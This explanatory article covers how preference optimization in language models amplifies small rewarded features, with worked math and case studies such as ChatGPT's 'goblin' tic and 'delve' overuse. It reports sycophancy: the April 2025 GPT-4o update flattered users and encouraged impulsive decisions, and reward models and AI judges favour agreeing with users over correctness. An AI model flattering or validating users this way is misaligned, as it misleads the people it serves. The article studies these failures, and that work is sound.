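# Why preference optimization amplifies small rewarded features far beyond their reward share

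## What does preference optimization do, and when is a feature amplified?

Preference optimization is a stage in training a language model. Developers show people, or models standing in for them, several answers to the same prompt, record which one they prefer, and adjust the model to produce more answers like it. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was used to train the first ChatGPT. RLHF made models much easier to talk to but also left them with tics. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists stock phrases such as "Certainly!", hedging, over-apologizing and flattering the user among the common signs of too much optimization in early chat models.

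An opening "Certainly!" is probably worth little to anyone, yet it can end up in a great many answers. We need some terms to state this puzzle exactly.

### From raw text to a reward

A developer starts with a pretrained model, a network that has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge quantity of text. Such a model continues text rather than answering questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" The developer therefore trains it next on prompts paired with good answers. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, uses the same next-token prediction on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of text. Afterward, the model replies that the capital is Paris.

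Good example answers are expensive to write. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) points out that judging answers can be easier than writing them, and the rest of the pipeline relies on judgments. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the classic version, which OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The supervised stage used about 13,000 prompts, the comparisons 33,000, and the final optimization 31,000. The labelers who produced the training data agreed with each other on which answer was better 72.6% of the time, which the researchers considered high for such an open-ended task.

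Comparisons cover only the answers that someone has compared. To score new ones, the developer trains a reward model: usually a copy of the language model whose output layer gives a single number instead of a next token. The link between that number and the labelers' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the outcome of paired contests:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ),  where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

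Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are two answers to it, r(x, y) is the reward model's score for an answer, and the left side is the probability that a labeler prefers y₁ to y₂. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores 0.5 higher than the other wins 62% of comparisons, one that scores 1 higher wins 73%, and one that scores 2 higher wins 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible by minimizing −log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) ) averaged over all pairs, where y_c is the chosen answer and y_r is the rejected one.

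The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes nothing, so the score a reward model gives one answer has no meaning by itself. The reward for "Certainly!" can therefore be defined only as how much higher an answer scores with it than without it.

### The objective

The developer now has one model that writes and another that scores, and wants the writer to score well. From this point on the language model goes by the name policy, the usual term in reinforcement learning for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. An action here is a whole answer. The standard objective is to find the policy π that maximizes

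E( r(x, y) ) − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

E is the average over prompts x from a training set and answers y that the policy samples for them. The reference policy π_ref is the model at the start of the stage, normally after supervised fine-tuning. KL measures how far the policy has moved from the reference, and β sets how heavily the objective penalizes that movement.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers like those it learned from, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers (mode collapse). One would therefore expect the penalty to limit a verbal tic.

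A large β holds the policy close to its starting point, and a small β means strong optimization. Some authors use the letter the other way round: Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, put 1/β in front of the KL term, so their large β is a small one here. The value of β also tells one little without the scale of the rewards. As Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, note, multiplying every reward by some factor has the same effect on the best policy as dividing β by that factor. (A best policy exists and has an exact formula, a reweighted copy of the reference policy.)

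KL divergence is easiest to see with two outcomes. Suppose an answer either opens with "Certainly!" or does not, and that the reference policy opens this way 2% of the time while the trained policy does so 50% of the time. For each outcome, take the logarithm of the ratio between the new probability and the old one, then average these logarithms using the new probabilities:

0.50 · ln(0.50 / 0.02) + 0.50 · ln(0.50 / 0.98) = 1.61 − 0.34 = 1.27 nats

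A nat is the unit of divergence when it is calculated with natural logarithms. If the trained policy reached 98%, the divergence would be 3.74 nats. The divergence is averaged over the trained policy's own answers, so the penalty is largest when that policy often does what the reference rarely did. Swapping the two policies changes the result, in the 50% case from 1.27 nats to 0.60.

Policy entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability, without comparing it to another policy. It is minus the average log probability of the outcomes the policy samples. In the same example, the entropy is 0.10 nats when "Certainly!" opens 2% of answers, 0.69 at 50% (the maximum for two outcomes), and 0.10 again at 98%. The policies at 2% and 98% are equally predictable, even though the KL divergence between them is 3.74 nats. Low entropy means that the policy rarely samples the alternatives to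 its favored outcome, whichever outcome that is.

### PPO, GRPO, DPO and best-of-n

InstructGPT was trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization). The policy writes an answer, called a rollout, to each prompt in a batch, and the reward model scores it. The training code subtracts the KL penalty from the reward at each token. A separate value model estimates how much reward to expect at each point in the answer, and the advantage is the actual reward minus this estimate. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable. PPO introduced a limit on each step. With the limit at 20%, for example, a well-rewarded token stops contributing to the update once it has become 1.2 times as probable as it was when the policy wrote the batch. The limit resets with each batch, so it slows the policy's change, but how far the policy can eventually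 move depends on the KL penalty.

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems, does not use a value model. The policy generates a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question and a β of 0.04, with the KL term in the training loss instead of the reward. Because of the division, a tiny difference in reward can produce the same advantages as a large one. Four answers with rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 1.02 receive advantages of −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73, as do four answers with rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 3. Lambert reports that some researchers have proposed leaving out the division because it gives extra weight to questions on which the answers' rewards barely vary.

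DPO (direct preference optimization) needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh samples. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the objective above so that the policy supplies its own reward: β times the logarithm of how much more probable an answer has become since the start of training. Putting this quantity into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that a developer can minimize directly on the labelers' pairs:

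L = −E( log σ( β · log( π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x) ) − β · log( π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x) ) ) )

At the first step the policy and the reference are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and the loss is 0.69 on every pair. The loss falls as the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Pairs that the policy still orders wrongly get the most weight. The pairs are a fixed dataset whose answers often come from other models, so a DPO run can raise or lower the probability of text that the policy would seldom have written.

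In best-of-n, the model writes n answers, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. The model's weights do not change. A larger n means stronger selection, and Shapira and colleagues treat n and β as two controls on the same kind of pressure toward high-reward answers. Best-of-n is useful for experiments because it shows the effect of the reward model's scores without a learning algorithm in between. If the developer then fine-tunes the model on the winning answers, which changes the weights, the procedure becomes rejection sampling.

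Developers now combine these methods and repeat them. Tülu 3, a fully documented recipe that Lambert helped to build, uses about a million supervised examples, then about a million preference pairs, then reinforcement learning on some 10,000 prompts whose answers a program can check. By 2026, leading commercial models go through many rounds. Lambert writes that most RLHF implementations still use a KL penalty, but many set-ups for training models to reason have switched it off. Where the penalty is used, it only discourages the policy from moving away from where it was at the start of the current stage. For example, the iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* makes the current policy the new reference at the start of each iteration.

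### Features and their share of the reward

A feature is any property of an answer that one can detect and count, such as a particular word like "goblin", a list format, the length in tokens, or agreement with the user. Lamparth and colleagues define it formally as a function that assigns a number to each pair of prompt and answer. A feature is not good or bad by definition, and the same one can improve some answers and spoil others, as a numbered list does in a recipe and in a letter of condolence.

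Prevalence is the fraction of a model's answers that show the feature. Shapira and colleagues measure sycophancy this way, as the average rate at which a model endorses a false belief that the user's prompt conveys.

The reward gap, Δ, is the average difference in reward between answers with the feature and otherwise similar answers without it. Shapira and colleagues instead compare the plain averages of the two groups. That is the right comparison for predicting where a policy will drift, but it also includes the effect of whatever tends to accompany the feature. If answers with lists also happen to be more thorough, part of the difference between the plain averages is reward for thoroughness, and comparing similarly thorough answers removes that part.

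Reward share is the fraction of the variance in reward, across answers sampled from the model, that the feature accounts for. This is a working definition, not a standard term. For a feature with prevalence p that is unrelated to everything else that earns reward,

reward share = p(1 − p)Δ² / Var(r)

where Var(r) is the variance of the reward across answers. The nearest published relative is what Lamparth and colleagues call linear reliance: the coefficient on a feature in the best linear approximation of the reward. That coefficient resembles Δ. Reward share also takes into account how often answers differ in the feature at all, so a generous bonus for something very rare still makes for a small share.

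A feature's reward share can be very small. Suppose differences in answer quality give the reward a standard deviation of 1, and a certain word appears in 2% of answers and adds 0.5 to the reward wherever it appears, regardless of quality. The word contributes 0.02 · 0.98 · 0.5² = 0.0049 to the variance, compared with 1 from quality, so its reward share is about 0.5%.

This would be hard to see in the data. In fewer than 4% of random pairs of answers, exactly one answer would contain the word. If the two answers in such a pair were equally good, a labeler would pick the one with the word 62% of the time. Across all answers, the correlation between the word and the reward is 0.07. A developer who read the highest-scoring answers to learn what the reward model scores highly would find good answers, few of which contain the word.

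A feature's reward share depends on the set of answers as well as on the reward model. If the same word, with the same bonus, appeared in half of all answers, its share would be nearly 6%. Comparisons between features therefore need a common starting point, and the natural one is the reference policy, the model before preference optimization.

Amplification here means a rise in prevalence that is large relative to the feature's reward share. A word with a share of 0.5% that goes from 2% of answers to 60% is amplified. Shapira and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any increase that optimization causes. The narrower sense excludes increases that a large reward share explains, such as when a model learns to answer nearly always in the user's own language because labelers strongly and consistently prefer it.

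By this measure, quality matters about two hundred times as much as the word. Training can still raise the word's prevalence far above its original 2%, even though one might expect it to pursue each source of reward according to its size, using nearly all of the permitted KL divergence for better answers and leaving the word's prevalence almost unchanged.

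## Where has this been seen in deployed models?

The best-documented case is ChatGPT's overuse of the word "goblin". From late 2025, ChatGPT used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors more and more over several model versions before OpenAI traced the habit to a reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives figures from inside a commercial training run, which is rare, but leaves out those needed to calculate a reward share.

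### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and staff were checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. This did not seem especially alarming at the time. OpenAI gives only relative figures, so the 175% rise could have been from 1 answer in 100,000 to 1 in 36,000, or from 2% of answers to 5.5%.

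Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and they were concentrated in one of the personalities that ChatGPT users could choose for the model. Choosing a personality added instructions to the start of every conversation, and the "Nerdy" one told the model to be playful and to undercut pretension through its use of language. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as everywhere else. OpenAI reasoned that the mentions would have been more evenly spread if the model had merely picked up an internet fashion.

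A model told to be playful will use playful words whatever its training rewarded, so the concentration alone is weak evidence that training rewarded these words. But the Nerdy personality also had its own reward signal in reinforcement learning. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to help compare answers the model had written during training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The Nerdy reward was higher for answers with either word in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. That figure is a share of datasets, not of individual comparisons, and it doesn't show how large the difference was in each dataset.

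The Nerdy reward was meant to encourage a playful style, and playful answers probably mention goblins more often. Answers containing "goblin" could therefore have scored higher because of their general tone, even if the word itself added nothing to the score. Someone could test this by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word, leaving the rest of the answer unchanged, and scoring it again. OpenAI reports no such test, so the audit does not show how much of the reward gap came from the word itself.

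OpenAI also doesn't give the size of the gap, but it writes that it "unknowingly gave particularly high rewards" for creature metaphors, which suggests that the gap was not small. The reward share may still have been small. If the word initially appeared in 1 in 1,000 answers and raised the reward by two standard deviations, its share was only 0.4%. So the goblins are probably a case of amplification, but nobody outside OpenAI has the figures to confirm it.

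The training code applied the Nerdy reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI tracked creature mentions during training with and without that prompt, and both rose by nearly the same relative proportion. If mentions under the Nerdy prompt grew tenfold, for example, mentions elsewhere also grew about tenfold, from a much lower level. OpenAI infers that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training to other prompts, which is possible because the model uses the same weights for every prompt. The parallel rise would also fit some other reward or dataset that favored creatures under every prompt, and OpenAI describes no run without the Nerdy reward that could rule this out.

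OpenAI also searched the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" turned out to be tics as well, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. From this, OpenAI infers a feedback loop in which the reward makes a word more common in rollouts, some of the rollouts become fine-tuning data, and the model trained on them produces the word even more readily. OpenAI does not say how many examples it found, and how much they contributed to the habit is conjecture.

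In mid-March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and creature words became rarer in GPT-5.4 Thinking's answers. The drop is weak evidence about training, since removing a prompt responsible for two-thirds of the goblin mentions would have made them rarer anyway. OpenAI also removed the reward that favored goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had begun training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

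For Codex, OpenAI resorted to an instruction that names six creatures and forbids the model to talk about these or any other animals unless they are unambiguously relevant to the user's query. The programmer Willison (2026) posted the wording on his blog. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* reports that the model-comparison site Arena found creature words increasing across GPT models in its own traffic, where no such instruction applied. This finding confirms the habit but does not show what caused it.

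The evidence that preference optimization was responsible is strong by the standards of commercial models. OpenAI examined the rewards in the training run, found one that favored the feature, and saw the feature increase as training went on. The evidence does not include a second run that differs only in that reward. A model trained after the reward was removed would provide a nearly as good comparison, but OpenAI's report has no figures for one.

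### Sycophancy in GPT-4o

OpenAI had a more serious problem a year earlier. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on April 27 to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

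OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said only that the April update had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025), explains that reinforcement learning for ChatGPT combines several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, and that their relative weights shape the model's behavior. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data.

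Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company added that user feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers, and that this had likely amplified the shift.

As an invented example of how such a combination can work, suppose that agreeing with a mistaken user lowers the primary reward by 0.2 and raises the thumbs-up reward by 0.6. If only the primary reward counts, the reward gap for agreement is −0.2, so training discourages it. If the thumbs-up reward gets 30% of the weight, the gap becomes 0.7 · (−0.2) + 0.3 · 0.6 = +0.04. The gap is small, but training now encourages agreement, even though 70% of the weight is still on a reward that penalizes it. OpenAI has not published the actual weights or gaps.

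OpenAI's checks before the launch did not stop the update. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, but no evaluation used to approve launches tracked sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but that test relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, so a model that had learned to earn approval by agreeing would have scored well. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

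The update almost certainly caused the problem, since OpenAI dealt with it by going back to the earlier model. It is less clear which part of the update was responsible. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have played a part". It mentions no experiment that removed only the thumbs-up reward, and gives no rate of sycophancy before or after the update. It also reported that users' stored memories sometimes made the effect worse, which would happen during conversations, not in training. The thumbs-up reward is a plausible main cause, but the public evidence for this is OpenAI's own judgment.

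### "Delve" and other overused words

Researchers outside the companies have mostly studied individual words, which anyone can count. These words also affect writing outside ChatGPT, because people paste its text into their own. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), one analysis of vocabulary in more than 15 million biomedical abstracts implies that authors used a language model on at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024.

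Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words, including "delve" and "intricate", whose use in biomedical abstracts jumped between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason and which ChatGPT-3.5 also overused when writing abstracts. The words were far rarer in news text, Wikipedia and older scientific abstracts than in ChatGPT's writing, so the model was probably not just copying its training data. Juzek and Ward also checked a collection of regional varieties of English and found no support for the popular theory that "delve" came from the English of countries where AI companies hire their raters, such as Nigeria.

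To test for an effect of human feedback, Juzek and Ward compared Meta's Llama 2 before and after fine-tuning and RLHF. They measured how unpredictable abstracts by people and by ChatGPT were to each version. The two kinds were about equally unpredictable to the earlier version (1.62 and 1.63 on their scale), but ChatGPT's were clearly more predictable to the later one (0.89, against 1.05 for the human ones). Fine-tuning, RLHF or both had moved Llama toward ChatGPT's style, though ChatGPT's abstracts differ from human ones in much more than the 21 overused words.

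Juzek and Ward also had participants from India rate abstracts. In 607 ratings, abstracts with the overused words did no better than abstracts without them, and when "delve" appeared in the first sentence, participants preferred the other version. Juzek and Ward suspect that people had by then learned to associate the word with ChatGPT. If so, raters in 2024 are a poor guide to what raters liked before ChatGPT came out. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) overstates the study by citing it as having concluded that RLHF is the most likely origin of the words. Juzek and Ward left that question open, as *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) correctly notes.

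In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had the Base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.2 continue 9,853 abstracts from their first halves. Base is the pretrained model; Instruct has also gone through supervised fine-tuning and DPO. "Nuanced" was 8,342% more frequent in Instruct's continuations, rising from 0.6 to 51.4 occurrences per million words. In a corpus of 2.3 million words, 0.6 per million is only one or two occurrences, so the exact percentage means little. The increase for "underscore", from 4.3 to 124.9 per million, is more reliable because it starts from a higher count.

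Juzek and Ward then generated hundreds of versions of each of 50 abstracts and picked 30 pairs for raters to compare. The two versions in each pair were about the same length, but one had many of the words that Instruct favors and the other had few. They left out versions with the most notorious words. The raters came from countries in the Global South, where AI companies often recruit. Across the 4,039 ratings left after exclusions, raters chose the version with more of the favored words 52.4% of the time.

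In the Bradley-Terry formula, a win rate of 52.4% corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.1 for a whole group of words combined. A preference this slight could go unnoticed in a dataset and still shape a model, but it is also barely distinguishable from no preference. A simple test that treats all ratings as independent gives p < 0.01. But each person rated up to 20 pairs, and Juzek and Ward fitted a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between items. Their model implies a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so the plausible range includes 50%. The very high significance they report for this model comes from comparing the win rate with zero instead of 50%. In the pairs where the wordier version contained "nuanced", the word that had increased the most, participants chose that version only 46.6% of the time.

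Comparing Base with Instruct also cannot separate the effect of DPO from that of the supervised fine-tuning before it. Juzek and Ward argue that fine-tuning is not known to cause overuse of words, but more recent evidence suggests that it can strengthen a different habit. *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) studied the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y", which five commercial models use 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as people do. The paper tracked this construction through the training stages of five families of open models. It became more frequent with supervised fine-tuning in all five, then rose again with DPO in the two that have a published DPO stage, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2.

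In the preference data for those two families, the answers raters chose were also more likely to contain the construction than the answers they rejected, by 14.7% in Tülu 3 and 26.5% in OLMo 2. These are relative differences, so if 10% of rejected answers in Tülu 3 contained it, about 11.5% of chosen answers would. Peng and colleagues also ran the kind of test that is missing from the goblin report. They changed "not X, but Y" to "Y, not X" in otherwise identical answers and kept the pairs that a separate model rated as equally good. Three of the five reward models they tested scored the original higher in 73% to 78% of the comparisons that were not ties.

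That is good evidence that some reward models give higher scores to the phrasing itself, but it does not show that those scores caused the overuse. Peng and colleagues describe their comparison of training stages as observational and call for controlled retraining. Most of the open models they tested used the construction more after fine-tuning, but still less than people do. The case is weaker still for "delve", because the only raters Juzek and Ward asked about the word disliked it.

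## How does a slight preference in the data become a reward advantage?

When a labeler picks one answer over another, the dataset records the choice but not the reason for it. The winner may have been more accurate, but it may also have been longer, opened with "Certainly!" and ended with a list. The reward model is trained only on which answers won and lost, so it can learn to give higher scores for any property that is more common among winners, even one that didn't affect the labelers' decisions.

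Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) showed this in *From Constitutions to Control* by planting a bias. In their task, a model recommends one of two jobs to a person, one in a mostly female field and one in a mostly male field. They flipped a growing share of the preference labels toward the gender stereotype, trained ordinary reward models on these labels, and fine-tuned language models on the answers that scored highest. The more labels they flipped, the more often the fine-tuned models recommended the stereotypical job. Stereotyped film recommendations also increased, although the training had covered only jobs. Only the labels differed between these runs, so they must have caused the change.

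### From a win rate to a reward gap

To find out how much reward a preference is worth, one can solve the Bradley-Terry formula for the difference in scores. If answers with a feature win a fraction w of their comparisons with otherwise equal answers that lack it, then

Δ = ln( w / (1 − w) )

A win rate of 55% gives a reward gap of 0.20, 60% gives 0.41, and 99% gives 4.6. Each percentage point adds about 0.04 to the gap near 50%, but going from 98% to 99% adds 0.7.

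Suppose, for simplicity, that the reward model adds a fixed bonus to answers containing a certain word. During training, each pair in which only the winner contains the word raises the bonus, and each pair in which only the loser contains it lowers the bonus. Pairs in which both answers or neither contain the word have no effect. The bonus settles when the reward model's predicted win rate for answers with the word, against answers without it, matches the rate in the data. If the word appears in 2% of answers, about 392 of 10,000 random pairs will have it on one side only. If the answer with the word wins 216 of these and loses 176, and the answers are otherwise equal, the bonus settles at 0.20.

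Answers usually also differ in quality, which hides part of the preference for the word. If quality has a standard deviation of 1, as in the earlier example, a bonus of 0.20 raises the word's win rate across random pairs to only about 54%. A win rate of 55% would then imply a bonus of about 0.27.

The formula also measures how consistently raters prefer one answer, not how strongly. If two answers differ in a single word, nearly all raters might choose the version with the word even though they would hardly mind getting the other. The win rate could then be 99% and the reward gap 4.6, more than twice the gap for a pair in which the better answer wins 88% of the time. People are seldom this consistent, but a language model acting as the judge can be, because it may give the same verdict every time. A faint bias in an AI judge can therefore produce a large reward gap.

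### Liking, company and error

A feature can get a reward advantage because raters like the feature itself, because it tends to accompany something else they like, or because the reward model is wrong about it. The comparisons look much the same in all three cases.

A feature such as a list can gain reward because it tends to appear in answers that raters prefer for other reasons. Suppose raters care only about thoroughness, which is worth 1 point of reward, and 70% of answers with lists are thorough, against 30% of those without. An answer with a list will then beat one without a list 59% of the time. A reward model that could detect lists but not thoroughness would give lists a bonus of 0.37, and one that measured thoroughness perfectly would give them none. Real reward models fall in between. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about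 the features it finds in preference data, which a model can learn even if they did not cause anyone's choice.

Luck can also produce a gap. In 50,000 pairs, a word that appears in 0.1% of answers will be in only one of the two answers in about 100 pairs. If raters don't care about the word, the answer containing it should win about 50 of these, but about 3% of the time it will win 60 or more. Among 1,000 such words, nearly 30 would seem to earn a reward bonus of at least 0.4. A real reward model generalizes across similar words instead of learning a separate bonus for each one. This evens out some of the luck but can also extend a bonus to words that no rater ever judged.

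### Do raters prefer typical text?

Most features concern only some answers, but one proposed preference would affect them all. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters favor typical text, meaning text that is familiar and easy to predict. They cite psychological research in which people came to like things more after seeing them often, and judged text that was easy to process to be truer and better. As a measure of typicality they use the probability that a pretrained model assigns to an answer, since such a model has learned what text usually looks like. Their formula for the reward amounts to

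reward = usefulness + α · ln π_base(y|x) + noise

where usefulness is how good the answer really is, π_base(y|x) is the probability that the pretrained model assigns to it, and α is the weight of typicality. If α is positive, raters prefer the more typical of two equally useful answers.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which each answer is rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. They measured each answer's typicality by its average log probability per token under a base model, then fitted a Bradley-Terry model to see how well the difference in typicality predicted which answer had the higher helpfulness rating. α was 0.57 with the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base, with a standard error of 0.07 in both cases. An answer one standard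 deviation more typical than its rival got the higher rating about 59% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.35 to 0.39. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted statistically for correctness, α was 0.46 and 0.49, respectively.

Chance cannot explain these results, but quality might explain part of them. Two answers with the same correctness rating can still differ in clarity, coherence and completeness. Clumsy or muddled sentences are harder to predict than good ones, so some of α may be reward for good writing. Text also tends to become more predictable as it goes on, so long answers often have a higher average probability per token, and raters may prefer longer answers. The regression on the matched pairs includes no variables for writing quality or length, so it can't separate their effects from a preference for familiar text.

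The formula also uses the log probability of the whole answer, which is a sum over its tokens, whereas Zhang and colleagues fitted α to averages per token. Suppose two answers of 200 tokens differ by 0.1 nats per token. Multiplying this average difference by α = 0.57 gives the more typical answer 0.057 more reward, so it wins 51% of comparisons. Multiplying the summed difference by the same α gives it 11.4 more reward, so it wins practically all of them, which is unlike any rater's choices. For answers of this length, α in the formula should be closer to 0.003 than to 0.57. The size of α determines how much typicality bias sharpens the policy, that is, concentrates it on answers that were already likely.

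Zhang and colleagues also checked four other preference datasets with five smaller base models, using 2,500 pairs from each dataset. The preferred answer was the more probable one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, depending on the dataset and model. The margin of error is about 2 percentage points, so the lowest figure is compatible with no bias, but most are clearly above 50%. But these pairs were not matched on correctness, and in one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, GPT-4 supplied the labels. An earlier draft of *Verbalized Sampling* interpreted the same percentages as evidence that base models already share raters' preferences before any preference training. The percentages fit either that interpretation or a rater bias toward probable text, since a good base model should find good answers somewhat more probable than bad ones.

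The evidence for a positive α is therefore fairly strong, but it is uncertain how much of α comes from a preference for familiar text. Such a preference would help explain stock phrases and repeated jokes, but not goblins, which are rare in ordinary text and should lose reward for being unexpected.

### What reward models overvalue

Peng and colleagues tested reward models on answers that differed only in one turn of phrase. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, ran the same kind of test for length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, and also had people compare the versions. A language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Each pair consisted of these two rewrites, so any quirks the model introduced would be in both. Three people judged each of the 100 pairs for every feature.

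The four reward models in the study agreed with people most about lists. They scored the version with a list higher in 89.5% of pairs and contradicted the human majority in only about 15%. For jargon and vagueness, they contradicted the majority in more than half of the pairs. Across all five features, a strong reward model tended to prefer the version with more of the feature (average correlation +0.36), while people slightly preferred the version with less (−0.12).

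Part of this came from the training data. All four reward models were trained on the Skywork dataset, and Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of its pairs. When only one of the two answers had a list-like structure, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. All else being equal, these win rates would imply reward gaps of 0.64 and 0.18.

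The explanation for jargon may be that knowledgeable answers tend to win and contain technical terms, although adding technical terms to an answer does not make it more knowledgeable. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest another possibility, that people notice a feature more when it is the main difference between two answers. The judges also differed. The 100-pair tests used recruited participants, while Skywork combines several datasets, and Zhang and colleagues class its labels as a mixture of human and machine judgments.

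These percentages show how consistently the reward models favor a feature, not how large the reward gap is. A reward model always gives the same answer the same score, so a bonus of 0.01 for lists could make the list version win every pair of otherwise equal answers. The 89.5% for lists therefore cannot go into the formula for Δ. The study also used 100 pairs per feature and four reward models trained on the same data, so it is better at detecting large mismatches than at measuring them.

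*Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes a reward model whose scores often favored length and formatting over correctness. The results come from RM-Bench, a benchmark that pairs right answers with wrong ones and varies the style of both. Before any correction for bias, the model scored the right answer higher in 87.6% of pairs when the right answer had the more elaborate style, in 70.0% when the styles matched, and in only 42.0% when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style.

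Reward models can also favor agreement with the user over correctness. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models only on questions where they scored the right answer highest when the user suggested nothing. When the user suggested a wrong answer, all five favored agreeing with it often enough to be statistically significant, which ignorance of the right answer cannot explain. The four newer models did so much less than the oldest.

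Replacing human raters with AI ones does not reliably remove this bias. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, three commercial language models acting as judges chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half. Gaebler and colleagues had three open models rank answers according to Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy, and estimated how much each behavior affected the rankings. Sycophancy improved an answer's ranking with Gemma 3 12B, made almost no difference with Qwen3 14B, and worsened the ranking with GPT-OSS 20B.

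### Raters under strain

A rater's preferences may also vary with working conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that raters under sustained stress come to favor answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. Suppose that 20% of comparisons come from raters in this state, and that they are 15 percentage points more likely than usual to choose the validating answer. Its overall win rate would then rise from 50% to 53%, which gives a reward gap of 0.12.

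Hiring more raters under the same conditions would not remove this gap, because averaging does not cancel a shift in one direction. Random mistakes, by contrast, pull win rates toward 50% and so shrink reward gaps. If whole teams shift together, the usual checks on whether raters agree will not reveal the shift.

This is still an untested hypothesis. The documented strain among data workers comes mostly from content moderation and safety labeling, and little is known about the people who compare chatbot answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose their numbers for illustration and write that the size of the effect in actual RLHF systems "remains to be measured". Their proposed audit would look for preferences that drift during a work session or after many distressing prompts. The most direct test needs records of what each rater has seen, which only companies and their contractors have.

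### When the preference is real

Some of what researchers call bias may be what users want. Movva and colleagues looked for preferences in seven datasets without choosing in advance which features to test. They trained a small network to represent the difference between two answers with a few recognizable features, then estimated each feature's effect on the win rate with length held constant. On LMArena, a site where visitors vote between two models' answers, headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's win rate by 19 percentage points, and refusing the request lowered it by 31. In another dataset, the reasons some raters wrote for their choices matched at least one feature the network had found in the pair 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for features picked at random from those it had not found. Many raters were therefore at least aware of choosing an answer for such features.

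The same may be true of length. Lamparth and colleagues cite work in which two methods of removing length bias more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters favor the longer answer, which suggests that part of the length bonus reflected a real preference.

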